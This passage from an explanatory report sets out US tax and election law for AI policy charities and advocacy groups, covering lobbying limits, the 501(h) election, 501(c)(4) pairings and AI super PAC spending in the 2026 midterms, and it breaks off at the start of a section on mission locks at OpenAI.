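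The courts have not settled what counts as a "substantial" amount of lobbying. In *Seasongood v. Commissioner* (1955), an appeals court held that less than 5% of a group's time and effort was not substantial. In *Christian Echoes National Ministry v. United States* (1972), a different appeals court refused to rely on a percentage and weighed the group's political work against its aims and circumstances. According to Chung, that case also means that articles urging the public to react to general policy positions can be lobbying even if they name no bill. In *Haswell v. United States* (1974), a third court considered both the share of spending that went to lobbying and how important lobbying was to the group. Manny, writing in 2012, knew of no later ruling on the question.

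A group can fail to qualify as a charity however little it spends on lobbying. The IRS has held that an organisation cannot be a charity if it can achieve its main objective only through lobbying. A group founded solely to win a legal ban on training larger AI models would probably fail this test. A group founded to study the risks of such models would have a much better case, even if it also supported a ban.

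A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption, and then usually owes a tax of 5% of what it spent on lobbying that year. Managers who knowingly agreed to the spending may owe the same amount. Because the penalty is severe and the limit is unclear, a cautious board may avoid lobbying altogether. Manny cites a Johns Hopkins University survey of 872 nonprofits in which 48% said they did not lobby because they worried about breaking the law. Officials who worked on later Treasury rules summarized a 1987 congressional inquiry as finding that the existing rules "fail to deter abusers, but do deter nonabusers".

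### The 501(h) election

A charity can opt out of the vague test by filing a one-page form, Form 5768. After this 501(h) election, the IRS judges the charity's lobbying only by how much money it spends on it. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may file at any time during the tax year, so one that starts lobbying on a bill in the autumn can still elect for that year. The election lasts until the charity revokes it.

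The yearly allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of everything above $1.5 million. The allowance has a cap of $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance on grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public to press for or against legislation.

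An AI policy charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $162,500 on appeals to the public. The $650,000 consists of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of spending ($100,000 plus $75,000 plus $50,000) and $425,000 for the other $8.5 million, at 5%. A charity ten times as large may spend only about one and a half times as much on lobbying.

| Yearly spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending | Limit on appeals to the public |
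|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% | $162,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% | $250,000 |

A charity that overspends owes a 25% tax on the excess. If it breaks both limits, it pays tax only on the larger excess. Suppose the $10 million charity spends $700,000 on lobbying, including $250,000 on appeals to the public. It is $50,000 over its total allowance and $87,500 over its limit for appeals, so it owes 25% of $87,500, or $21,875.

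A charity that has made the 501(h) election loses its tax exemption for lobbying only if its lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150% of its total allowance for those years. A charity with an allowance of $650,000 a year has a four-year allowance of $2.6 million and a ceiling of $3.9 million. It could spend $1.5 million on lobbying in the year a major AI bill came to a vote and $650,000 in each of the other three, for a total of $3.45 million. It would owe $212,500 in tax for the year of the vote but would keep its exemption, as long as its spending on appeals to the public also stayed under a separate four-year ceiling of $975,000.

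A charity can exceed that second ceiling even when its total lobbying is well within the rules. In an example from the Treasury's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, a hypothetical charity spends $470,000 on lobbying over four years, when its allowances total $580,000. But $220,000 of this goes on appeals to the public, which is $2,500 over the ceiling for such appeals. The charity therefore loses its exemption for the following year and has to apply to the IRS again to get it back.

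Lobbying costs include staff pay, research, drafting and a share of the rent, but not the time of unpaid volunteers, however much they lobby. Manny argues that a charity that relies on volunteers, email and its website can therefore lobby almost without limit. This helps a mass-membership group more than a typical AI policy institute, whose lobbying depends on paid experts.

The formula allows a charity that spends less than $20 million a year to use more than 5% of its spending for lobbying. In *Seasongood*, the court found lobbying below 5% insubstantial. A much larger charity might be able to lobby more under the old test. If it spent $100 million a year, 5% would be $5 million, five times what the formula allows, but the charity couldn't be sure that the IRS or a court would accept that amount.

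Few charities elect despite these advantages. Manny reports that 12,795 had done so by the autumn of 2009, less than 1.3% of those eligible. The only explanation Manny can offer is that the rules are dauntingly complex. Some charity leaders also believe, wrongly, that they may not lobby at all.

### What counts as lobbying

The formula has its own definitions, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (2001) sets out with dozens of examples. A charity that stays on the default test cannot rely on these definitions.

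Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator or legislative employee that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to another government official counts only if that official may help shape the legislation and the message is mainly meant to influence it.

Grassroots lobbying is a communication with the public that refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to act. A charity encourages action if it does any of the following:

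- tells people to contact a legislator
- gives a legislator's address or telephone number
- supplies a petition, postcard or similar material to send
- names a legislator who will vote on the bill as opposed to the charity's view, as undecided, as the reader's own representative or as a member of the committee considering it

If any element is missing, the communication is generally not lobbying. For example, a charity can tell every reader of its newsletter that a named AI bill is excellent and that Congress should pass it, and none of the cost counts as lobbying as long as the charity does not encourage them to act in one of these ways. However, a paid advertisement on television, radio or a billboard, or in a general newspaper or magazine, may count as grassroots lobbying without any call to action if it appears within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill.

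According to the Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?*, a charity's appeal urging its own members to contact legislators counts as direct lobbying, so the charity can pay for it from the larger allowance. Members are people who have given more than a small amount of time or money.

"Specific legislation" includes proposals that no legislator has introduced yet, as well as Senate votes on the president's nominees. It does not include court cases, executive orders or the rules that government agencies write. Much of an AI policy group's work falls close to one of these boundaries.

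A charity's report can take a position on a bill without counting as lobbying. For example, a study of a bill that would make labs test their models before release is exempt as "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and if the charity does not send it only to people on one side. In one of the regulation's examples, a study of a pesticide qualifies even though it calls a pending bill a much needed remedy and names undecided senators. It would lose the exemption if it told readers to write to those senators. A "fact sheet" that leaves out the contrary evidence does not qualify.

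If a charity later mails a report to thousands of people with a letter urging them to contact Congress, the cost of the research itself can count as grassroots lobbying spending. Only costs paid in the six months before the mailing can count this way, and the charity can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the letter.

Testimony does not count as lobbying if a committee asked for it in writing. The Alliance for Justice gives the example of a charity's director who testifies in support of a clean air bill at a committee chair's written request. The request has to come from the committee or the legislature as a whole, and the answer has to be available to all its members. If the charity volunteers testimony on a bill, or writes to one senator's aide who asked for its view, it is lobbying unless another exception applies.

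Comments on an agency's proposed rule are not lobbying, even when they are detailed. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a group that sends a state agency a full set of draft rules for licensing day care a week after the legislature passes the licensing law. None of the cost counts as lobbying. An AI charity could do the same for an agency writing rules on model testing. The charity may still have to disclose some of this work, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a separate federal law, defines lobbying differently. According to Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying*, published by the law firm Venable, that law covers private contacts with senior officials about rules and executive orders, but not written comments in a public proceeding. A charity may have to register under it if an employee spends more than 20% of their time on lobbying.

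A charity that writes a model AI bill and urges a state senator to introduce it is lobbying directly, and the cost of preparing the bill for that purpose counts as lobbying too. Writing a technical standard is not always lobbying. The regulation gives the example of a group that writes a safety code for electrical wiring, which electricians use widely and several states have made law. Because the group wrote the code mainly to promote safety, only the cost of pressing legislators to adopt it is lobbying. A charity that wrote a standard for testing AI models could make the same argument, and its case would be stronger if labs were using the standard before any state considered it.

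A charity can sue an AI company, or ask a court to make an agency enforce an existing law, without using any of its lobbying allowance, because lawsuits are not attempts to influence legislation.

Whether an open letter calling for a pause in AI development is lobbying depends on what it asks for and whom it asks. The regulation's nearest example is a pamphlet that asks readers to send their legislators a coupon saying "I support a drug-free America". This is not lobbying, because the phrase does not refer to a particular proposal. A letter that asks labs to pause voluntarily is even further from lobbying. But a letter that asks Congress to ban training runs above a stated size probably does refer to a specific proposal. Sending it to members of Congress would then be direct lobbying, and asking the public to sign a petition to Congress would be grassroots lobbying. A letter calling for a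 treaty can count as lobbying once the president's representative has begun negotiating that treaty with other countries.

Campaigns on ballot measures count as direct lobbying, because the voters are acting as the legislature. A campaign starts to count when supporters first circulate the petition to put the measure on the ballot. A charity can therefore spend its whole lobbying allowance on persuading voters. The $10 million charity could put $650,000 into a state ballot measure on AI, but only $162,500 into urging the same voters to contact their legislators about a bill.

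### The ban on supporting candidates

Charities may do some lobbying, but they may not support or oppose candidates for public office at all. Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, added this ban, often called the Johnson Amendment, to the tax code in 1954. He compared it to the lobbying rule, which he wrongly described as denying tax exemption to every group that lobbied. According to Chung, the legislative record contains no other discussion of the ban.

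A charity that breaks the ban can lose its exemption. It may also owe a tax of 10% of what it spent, and a further 100% if it does not recover the money and take steps to prevent a repeat. A charity that paid $50,000 for advertisements praising a candidate would owe $5,000, and another $50,000 if it took neither step.

The ban on charities intervening in election campaigns covers more than endorsements. A charity can break it by publishing a voter guide that rates the candidates, compares their positions with the charity's own or covers only the issues the charity cares about. An AI safety scorecard for a congressional election could easily do all three. The IRS allowed one charity to print legislators' voting records next to its own positions, but that charity published them after each Congress had ended, for its usual small readership, and did not target places where elections were under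 way.

Charities may still take positions on policy during an election. A statement is more likely to count as campaigning if it names a candidate, appears close to the vote and concerns an issue on which the candidates differ. So if AI becomes a bigger issue in elections, a charity will have to be more careful about criticizing an officeholder's AI policy, even where the same criticism would have been routine a year earlier. Its staff may campaign in their private lives, but not in the charity's publications or at its events.

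Hamill (2026) writes in *Who Has Standing to Challenge the Johnson Amendment?* that the IRS is not currently litigating cases to enforce the ban. The IRS has also proposed an agreement that would limit enforcement against certain religious groups, according to Christianity Daily's *DOJ Defends IRS Agreement Limiting Johnson Amendment Enforcement for Churches*. A court dismissed the case in which the groups sought approval for the agreement, and in September 2026 the Justice Department asked an appeals court to revive the case, as da Silva (2026) reports in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB’s Johnson Amendment Case*. An AI charity would be unwise to rely on this limited enforcement, because the agreement would not cover it and a later administration could enforce the ban again.

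### The stricter rule for private foundations

A private foundation has no lobbying allowance. It generally owes a tax of 20% on what it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it does not correct the expenditure in time. A foundation that spent $200,000 lobbying for an AI bill would owe $40,000, and could then owe another $200,000. A manager who knowingly approved the expenditure may personally owe 5% of it, up to $10,000.

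But a foundation may give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project, up to the part of the budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million project on AI legislation and expects to spend $200,000 on lobbying, a foundation can give up to $800,000. According to Manny, the foundation owes no tax even if the charity later uses some of the grant to lobby.

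These rules make general support especially valuable to an AI policy charity. A foundation such as Good Ventures can help fund the charity's operations and let it decide how much to lobby within its own limit. If foundations give it only project grants, it has to find other donors to pay for its planned lobbying.

A foundation can also publish nonpartisan research, answer written requests from committees and discuss broad problems such as the risks of AI. The Pew Charitable Trusts, now one of METR's supporters, was a large foundation until it became a public charity in 2004. Manny says it did so in large part to escape the lobbying restrictions.

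### Why the Supreme Court upheld the limit

The First Amendment protects lobbying as a form of political speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), a nonprofit that wanted to influence tax policy argued that Congress could not make it give up lobbying in return for tax-deductible gifts. The nonprofit had taken over the work of a charity, which published a journal and brought lawsuits, and a 501(c)(4), which lobbied. The IRS refused to recognise the combined group as a charity because it planned to lobby too much.

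The Court ruled against the group unanimously. Its reasoning on free speech runs as follows:

1. A tax exemption or deduction is a form of subsidy, much like a cash grant.
2. Congress may not penalise a group for speaking, but it does not have to pay for the speech.
3. The lobbying limit leaves the group free to lobby with money that donors have not deducted.
4. The limit is therefore a refusal to subsidise lobbying, and does not infringe the right to free speech.

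If donors in the 35% tax bracket could deduct gifts that paid for unlimited lobbying, taxpayers would subsidize about a third of the cost, including for lobbying that many of them oppose.

The third step depends on the group having another way to lobby. The Court pointed out that the group could go back to using two organisations, with a 501(c)(4) to do the lobbying. The Court understood the IRS to require only that the two be separate corporations and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. It did not consider this a heavy burden.

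The group also complained of unequal treatment, because veterans' organisations could lobby without limit and still receive tax-deductible gifts. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court held that Congress has wide freedom to draw distinctions in tax law and could reasonably choose to reward veterans for their service. It added that the case would be different if Congress had used the tax code to suppress particular ideas. On this reasoning, Congress could not give a tax advantage to charities that favour rapid AI development and deny it to those that want a pause.

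The Court accepted that charities might serve their purposes better if they could lobby more, but left it to Congress to decide whether the benefit to the public would be worth the cost.

### Proposals to change the limits

Manny would let public charities lobby without limit, and thinks the benefit would be worth the cost. Manny argues that legislators need information from groups other than businesses, and that charities often speak for people who have few other advocates. Manny also finds the law inconsistent. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit because lobbying can promote social welfare, but the Treasury's definition of "charitable" also includes promoting social welfare.

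Another old argument for freer lobbying has weakened. When Congress debated the formula in the 1970s, supporters complained that businesses could deduct the cost of lobbying while charities faced a strict limit. Congress later withdrew much of that deduction. A lower court upheld the change, relying on *Regan*, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *American Society of Association Executives v. United States*. An AI company can still spend far more on lobbying than a charity, but a charity that lobbies within its limit now has a tax advantage that the company generally lacks.

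The main danger in removing the limit, and the one that worried Senator Reed, is that donors could lobby for their own interests with deductible money. Manny concedes that a group of donors could do this by setting up a charity and spreading their gifts widely enough to pass the public support test. For example, fifty investors in AI companies could fund a charity to lobby against testing requirements, and taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Manny would rely on disclosure and penalties for abuse. The private benefit rule would also help in theory, but the IRS would have to show that the lobbying served the investors more than the public. The investors would argue, many of them sincerely, that faster AI development benefits everyone.

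Manny's second choice is to keep the formula but abolish its $1 million ceiling, letting every charity spend the same percentage of its budget. The ceiling has not changed since 1976. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $4 million by 2012. Manny would also abolish the separate limit on appeals to the public, which dates from a time when the Treasury feared that charities would build up "slush funds" for mass campaigns. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation has since found no significant policy reason for that limit. Bills in both houses in 2003 would have removed it, but neither passed.

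The most convincing of these proposals is to make the formula the default, so that charities would have to opt out instead of in. By Manny's own account, vagueness and complexity hold charities back more than the spending limits do, and a well-advised group can already lobby a great deal. Most AI policy charities would gain little from a higher ceiling, which matters only to those that spend more than $17 million a year. A clear rule that applied automatically would help small charities that now avoid lobbying for fear of making a mistake.

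England and Wales judge a charity by its purpose and set no spending formula. In *McGovern v Attorney General* (1982), the High Court refused charitable status to a trust set up by Amnesty International because its purposes were political, and a body that exists to change the law still cannot be a charity. But a charity with another purpose, such as educating the public, may campaign for a new law to further that purpose. Guidance from the regulator, the Charity Commission, allows a charity to put most or even all of its resources into political activity for a time, as long as this does not become its reason for existing. Charities may not support a party or candidate. The English test is no more precise than the US test of "no substantial part", but it allows much more lobbying. An English charity could spend a whole year's budget on a campaign for an AI bill. If the US charity with a $10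 million budget and a 501(h) election spent a year's budget on lobbying, it would exceed its four-year ceiling of $3.9 million even if it did no lobbying in the other three years.

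## Advocacy groups, super PACs and paired organisations

A group that wants to lobby beyond a charity's limit can form a 501(c)(4). A 501(c)(4) may also support candidates, though nobody has defined precisely how much. Its donors can't deduct their gifts, and it gives up most foundation money, so many groups run a charity alongside it.

### How much election work a 501(c)(4) may do

A 501(c)(4) must be "primarily engaged" in promoting social welfare, and Treasury rules do not count supporting or opposing candidates as social welfare. Election work therefore cannot be its main activity, but no rule sets a percentage. According to Chung, the IRS considers how the group uses its money, staff, volunteers and buildings, and what each activity is for. Lawyers often advise keeping election work below half of spending, but a group at 45% still could not be certain that it complied.

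The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments, but it never finalized the rules. Congress has since used spending bills to stop the IRS from writing new ones.

A 2024 court decision may have tightened the limit. In *Memorial Hermann Accountable Care Organization v. Commissioner*, a case about a health-care group, a federal appeals court held that a 501(c)(4) may not have any substantial purpose other than social welfare. A group that spent 30% of its money on elections would probably pass the "primarily engaged" test but might fail the court's. Chung notes that courts have said little about how the two tests differ for political work, and the difference may not matter.

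The IRS refused 501(c)(4) status to an organisation that mainly rated candidates, even though it used nonpartisan criteria. A 501(c)(4) can publish an AI safety scorecard, but probably not as its main activity. A group also puts its status at risk if it mainly serves one party's interests.

A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections owes a 21% tax on that spending or on its net investment income, whichever is smaller. If it had $45,000 in net investment income and spent $200,000 supporting candidates, it would owe $9,450. It can avoid the tax by doing the election work through a separate political fund, which has to report its finances.

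A charity that loses its tax exemption for campaigning or for lobbying too much generally cannot become a 501(c)(4) afterwards.

### What a gift costs the donor

Donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) as charitable contributions, and the group also has a harder time getting other funding than a charity does. Employers' matching programmes often cover only charities. A private foundation may fund a 501(c)(4)'s charitable projects but not its lobbying, and it has to vet the group, sign a written agreement and collect reports on the spending. Many foundations avoid this work by giving only to public charities. Donor-advised funds, accounts at a public charity from which donors recommend grants, face similar rules.

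Starting in 2026, a 2025 law (Public Law 119-21) reduces the value of the lost deduction in two ways. Donors can no longer deduct the first part of their yearly giving, up to 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. The law also cuts itemised deductions by 2/37 for people in the 37% bracket, which limits their tax saving to 35 cents per dollar deducted.

Take a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a charity and makes no other gifts that year:

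- The first $25,000 earns no deduction, which leaves $975,000.
- At 35%, the deduction saves the donor $341,250 in federal tax.
- The gift therefore costs the donor $658,750.

A gift of $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor the same. More generally, for a top-bracket donor with income *A* who gives *G* to charity, the equivalent gift to a 501(c)(4) is *G* − 0.35 × (*G* − 0.005*A*). The 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. A state income tax deduction would raise that figure.

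The tax advantage of giving to charities can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 in total gets no deduction, because only donations above 0.5% of income, in this case $15,000, are deductible.

Many of the field's new donors hold shares in AI companies, which changes the calculation. If a donor bought shares for almost nothing and they are now worth $1 million, selling them would leave about $762,000 after federal capital gains tax of 23.8%. Giving them to a charity instead saves $341,250 in income tax, so the gift costs the donor $420,750 compared with selling. Giving shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoids the capital gains tax but earns no deduction. For the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) shares worth only about $552,000, so it would need to do about 1.8 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

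### Running a charity and a 501(c)(4) as a pair

In *Regan*, the Supreme Court left charities free to lobby through a separate 501(c)(4). In practice, the charity and the 501(c)(4) each have their own board meetings, bank account and tax return.

A charity and its partner 501(c)(4) can share staff and offices if the 501(c)(4) pays its full share. If an analyst at the charity earns $150,000 and spends 40% of her time lobbying for the 501(c)(4), the 501(c)(4) should pay the charity $60,000, plus 40% of the cost of her benefits and desk. Timesheets are usually used to show how she divided her time. The 501(c)(4) may subsidise the charity, but the charity may subsidise lobbying only up to its own legal limit. Chung notes that a charity can count as lobbying just by giving money to a group that lobbies, so a careful charity requires its partner to spend any grant only on charitable work. The charity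 can safely link to its partner's home page, since the IRS has said it will not pursue such cases.

The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, is paired with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation. The fund spent $139,139 in 2023, its first year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024 it took in $3.58 million and spent $2.39 million, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. That year it co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed the bill.

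The Action Fund paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024. A charity with the same total spending and a 501(h) election could have spent only about $270,000 on lobbying, so those fees would have put it far over the limit even before counting staff time.

The return also shows how the two organisations overlapped. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the charity, was the Action Fund's unpaid president and worked about five hours a week for it. The Action Fund had four employees of its own but listed the charity's web address, safe.ai. It also received donated services and facilities worth $98,798. The return does not identify the donor, which might have been the charity or, for example, a law firm giving free advice.

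Outsiders cannot tell from the Action Fund's tax return how the two organisations split their costs. The Fund reported being part of a consolidated audit, which normally covers organisations under common control, but also reported having no related organisation. The IRS's narrow definition of "related" may explain this. A donor who wants to know whether deductible money supports the lobbying would have to ask for the cost-sharing agreement.

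### Company lobbying and Anthropic's gifts

Even a well-funded safety group of this kind spends far less than the companies it lobbies about. The campaign-reform group Issue One counted $36 million in federal lobbying by eight of the largest technology, AI and social media companies in the first half of 2025, about fifteen times the Action Fund's total spending for 2024. Across all clients, lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first three quarters of 2025.

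These totals overstate the spending on AI. Federal lobbying reports list the issues a client raised but do not divide the money among them, so the totals can include all the lobbying spending of a company that lobbied mostly on antitrust or taxes and only once on AI. Not all of the money was spent opposing safety rules, either. But the gap would remain even if only a quarter of the $92 million, or $23 million, had concerned AI.

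The safety side gained a much larger advocacy group in 2026. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours stronger safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of this in February and gave another $20 million in July.

Both gifts are for public education and policy work, and Public First Action may not use them to influence any candidate's election, according to Anthropic (2026). But Axios (2026) reported that Public First Action has ties to three super PACs. A restricted gift can help with elections indirectly, because it frees other donors' money. It also gives a 501(c)(4) more room under the "primarily engaged" test. If a group spends $40 million on policy work, it can put tens of millions from other donors into elections before election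 work becomes its main activity. Nothing public shows that Public First Action planned its budget this way, but the restriction separates Anthropic from the group's election work less than it might appear to.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). In April the company formed AnthroPAC, an ordinary political committee that gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 each a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026).

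### The super PACs in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light-touch national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, the network around Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards.

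Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Public First's arms are Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, both of which The Texas Tribune (2026) found spending in Texas. Voters who see an advertisement from either PAC could not tell from its name that it is connected to AI.

AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors before the election, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The total includes donations from both sides of the dispute.

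The largest fight was over one House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that New York's governor signed in December 2025. When he ran in the Democratic primary for the 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In total, AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second in June.

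Leading the Future got the result it wanted, Bores's defeat, but perhaps little else. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the RAISE Act was already law. The attacks also made Bores far better known. He said afterwards that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. A losing candidate has reason to say this, but the sums involved give his claim some support. Public First lost despite outspending Leading the Future by nearly two to one.

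After the primaries both networks became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Sledge's (2026) analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

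The table lists the main contested races with AI money. The figures for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and the others come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.

| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
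| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
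| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Its ads in the Senate race in Kansas promoted AI and warned against left-wing politicians regulating it.

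### What the results can show about influence

A network's win rate is close to useless as a measure of its power, because a super PAC can raise it by giving to candidates who will win anyway. Soon after the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. The AI networks modelled themselves on the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of its 18 competitive races.

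The losses are hard to interpret too. Democrats won control of Congress, and anger about data centres shaped several important races (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, who might have lost with or without AI money. The same national swing helps explain Public First's success in Colorado. Its Alabama candidate lost to a Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans, which is better evidence of the national swing than of the effect of the $960,000 spent in the spring.

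White found that the crypto and AI industries together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the combined totals show little about AI spending.

Close primaries offer somewhat better evidence, because few people vote and party loyalty does not decide the outcome. Public First spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who finished the night just over 1,000 votes ahead. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) said the money probably helped. That is plausible, but almost any other factor could also explain so small a margin. In the Illinois primaries two weeks later, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often", according to Fortune (2026).

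The donors ultimately want to influence how legislators act on bills, which election results do not measure. For example, a legislator who has watched a super PAC spend $8 million against a colleague may quietly drop an AI bill. After November, legislators have less reason to be afraid, and some may decide that opposing AI companies wins votes. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was more cautious, telling Fortune (2026) in June that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. A better test than election results would compare how similar legislators who did and did not receive the money vote on AI bills in the new Congress.

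So the midterms are good evidence that money could not reliably get a candidate associated with the AI industry elected in a hostile year, though the spending may still have achieved something.

### Should donors move from research to advocacy?

In 2026 some people in AI safety urged donors to give to a 501(c)(4) instead of a research charity, in an amount that would cost them the same after tax. They argued that research charities in the field already receive tens of millions of dollars a year, with more coming from Anthropic's newly wealthy staff, while foundations and matching programmes largely cannot pay for lobbying. Coefficient Giving can, and gave Americans for Responsible Innovation $3 million in 2024, but it has reason to worry about its reputation when a group takes on particular companies or parties. Individual donors have neither problem, so on this argument their money should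 go further with groups that institutions don't fund.

The other part of the argument is that more research has little value until somebody wins the political fight. Competition gives a lab a reason to ignore a safety technique that slows it down or costs money, but a law can make every lab adopt it. This reasoning fits techniques that work but are expensive, and is weaker where nobody yet knows what to require. For example, legislators who want to mandate tests of AI models still need researchers to work out which tests are meaningful.

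Critics inside the field accept much of this but object to treating the tax code as the dividing line. Several charities do advocacy, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade Research and PauseAI US. The law allows them to write for the public, brief officials on the risks and lobby within limits, and some are short of money too. If large funders avoid advocacy about extinction risk in charities as well as in 501(c)(4)s, the subject matter deters them, and tax status explains less of the funding gap.

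The lobbying allowance makes this objection stronger than its proponents usually notice. A charity that spends $10 million a year, has made the 501(h) election and does not yet lobby can add $650,000 of direct lobbying. For the donor with a $5 million income, a general gift of $650,000 would cost $431,250 after tax. The same $431,250 given to a 501(c)(4) would pay for a third less lobbying. Until such charities use up their allowances, giving to them can be the cheaper way to fund lobbying, as long as the donor trusts them to do it and does not need a large campaign aimed at the public.

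It is also hard to tell which lobbyists are effective. Other experts can criticise a research group's papers, but a lobbyist's best work may be a private conversation that kept a bad clause out of a bill, and when a bill passes, everyone who worked on it can claim credit. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI, has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries and writes about its work in unusual detail. That helps donors, but the number of briefings measures effort rather than changed votes. One adviser to donors has estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. That estimate needs supporting evidence, given that about $15 million from one network did not win a primary in the Bores race.

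Political work can also damage a group's credibility. Public First Action describes itself as bipartisan, its super PACs back candidates of both parties, and in July it began a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Yet Republican legislators may remember mainly that the network helped unseat a Republican in Colorado. Opponents can also criticize its dependence on Anthropic, which sells AI and has a commercial interest in which rules Congress writes. Campaign Legal Center, which does not take the industry's side, lists donations from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders as part of one effort by "Big AI" to buy political influence.

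The damage can spread to research charities that have never endorsed a candidate, because the same few hundred people fund, staff and advise both the charities and the advocacy groups. A congressional aide who knows that a charity's president also runs an advocacy fund may discount the charity's next study. Donors who value that research have a reason to keep some distance between the two organisations, even where the law allows them to share an office.

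## Mission lock in a nonprofit, tested on OpenAI

A mission lock is any legal device that makes an organisation's purpose hard to change or abandon. Donors have to trust whoever will run a charity years from now, and a mission lock gives them some protection. Every charity has at least a weak one. OpenAI has strained its mission locks more than any other AI organisation. It began as a charity in 2015, and by October 2025 that charity held about a quarter of a company worth roughly $500 billion.

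### Assets, purpose and control

A mission lock can protect a charity's assets, its purpose or its control over its work, and it can protect one without protecting the others. Suppose a charity that tests AI models sells its testing business to a consultancy for a fair price of $50 million, then spends the money on school meals. The money is still in charitable use, but it no longer serves AI safety, and the people who run the tests now answer to the consultancy's owners.

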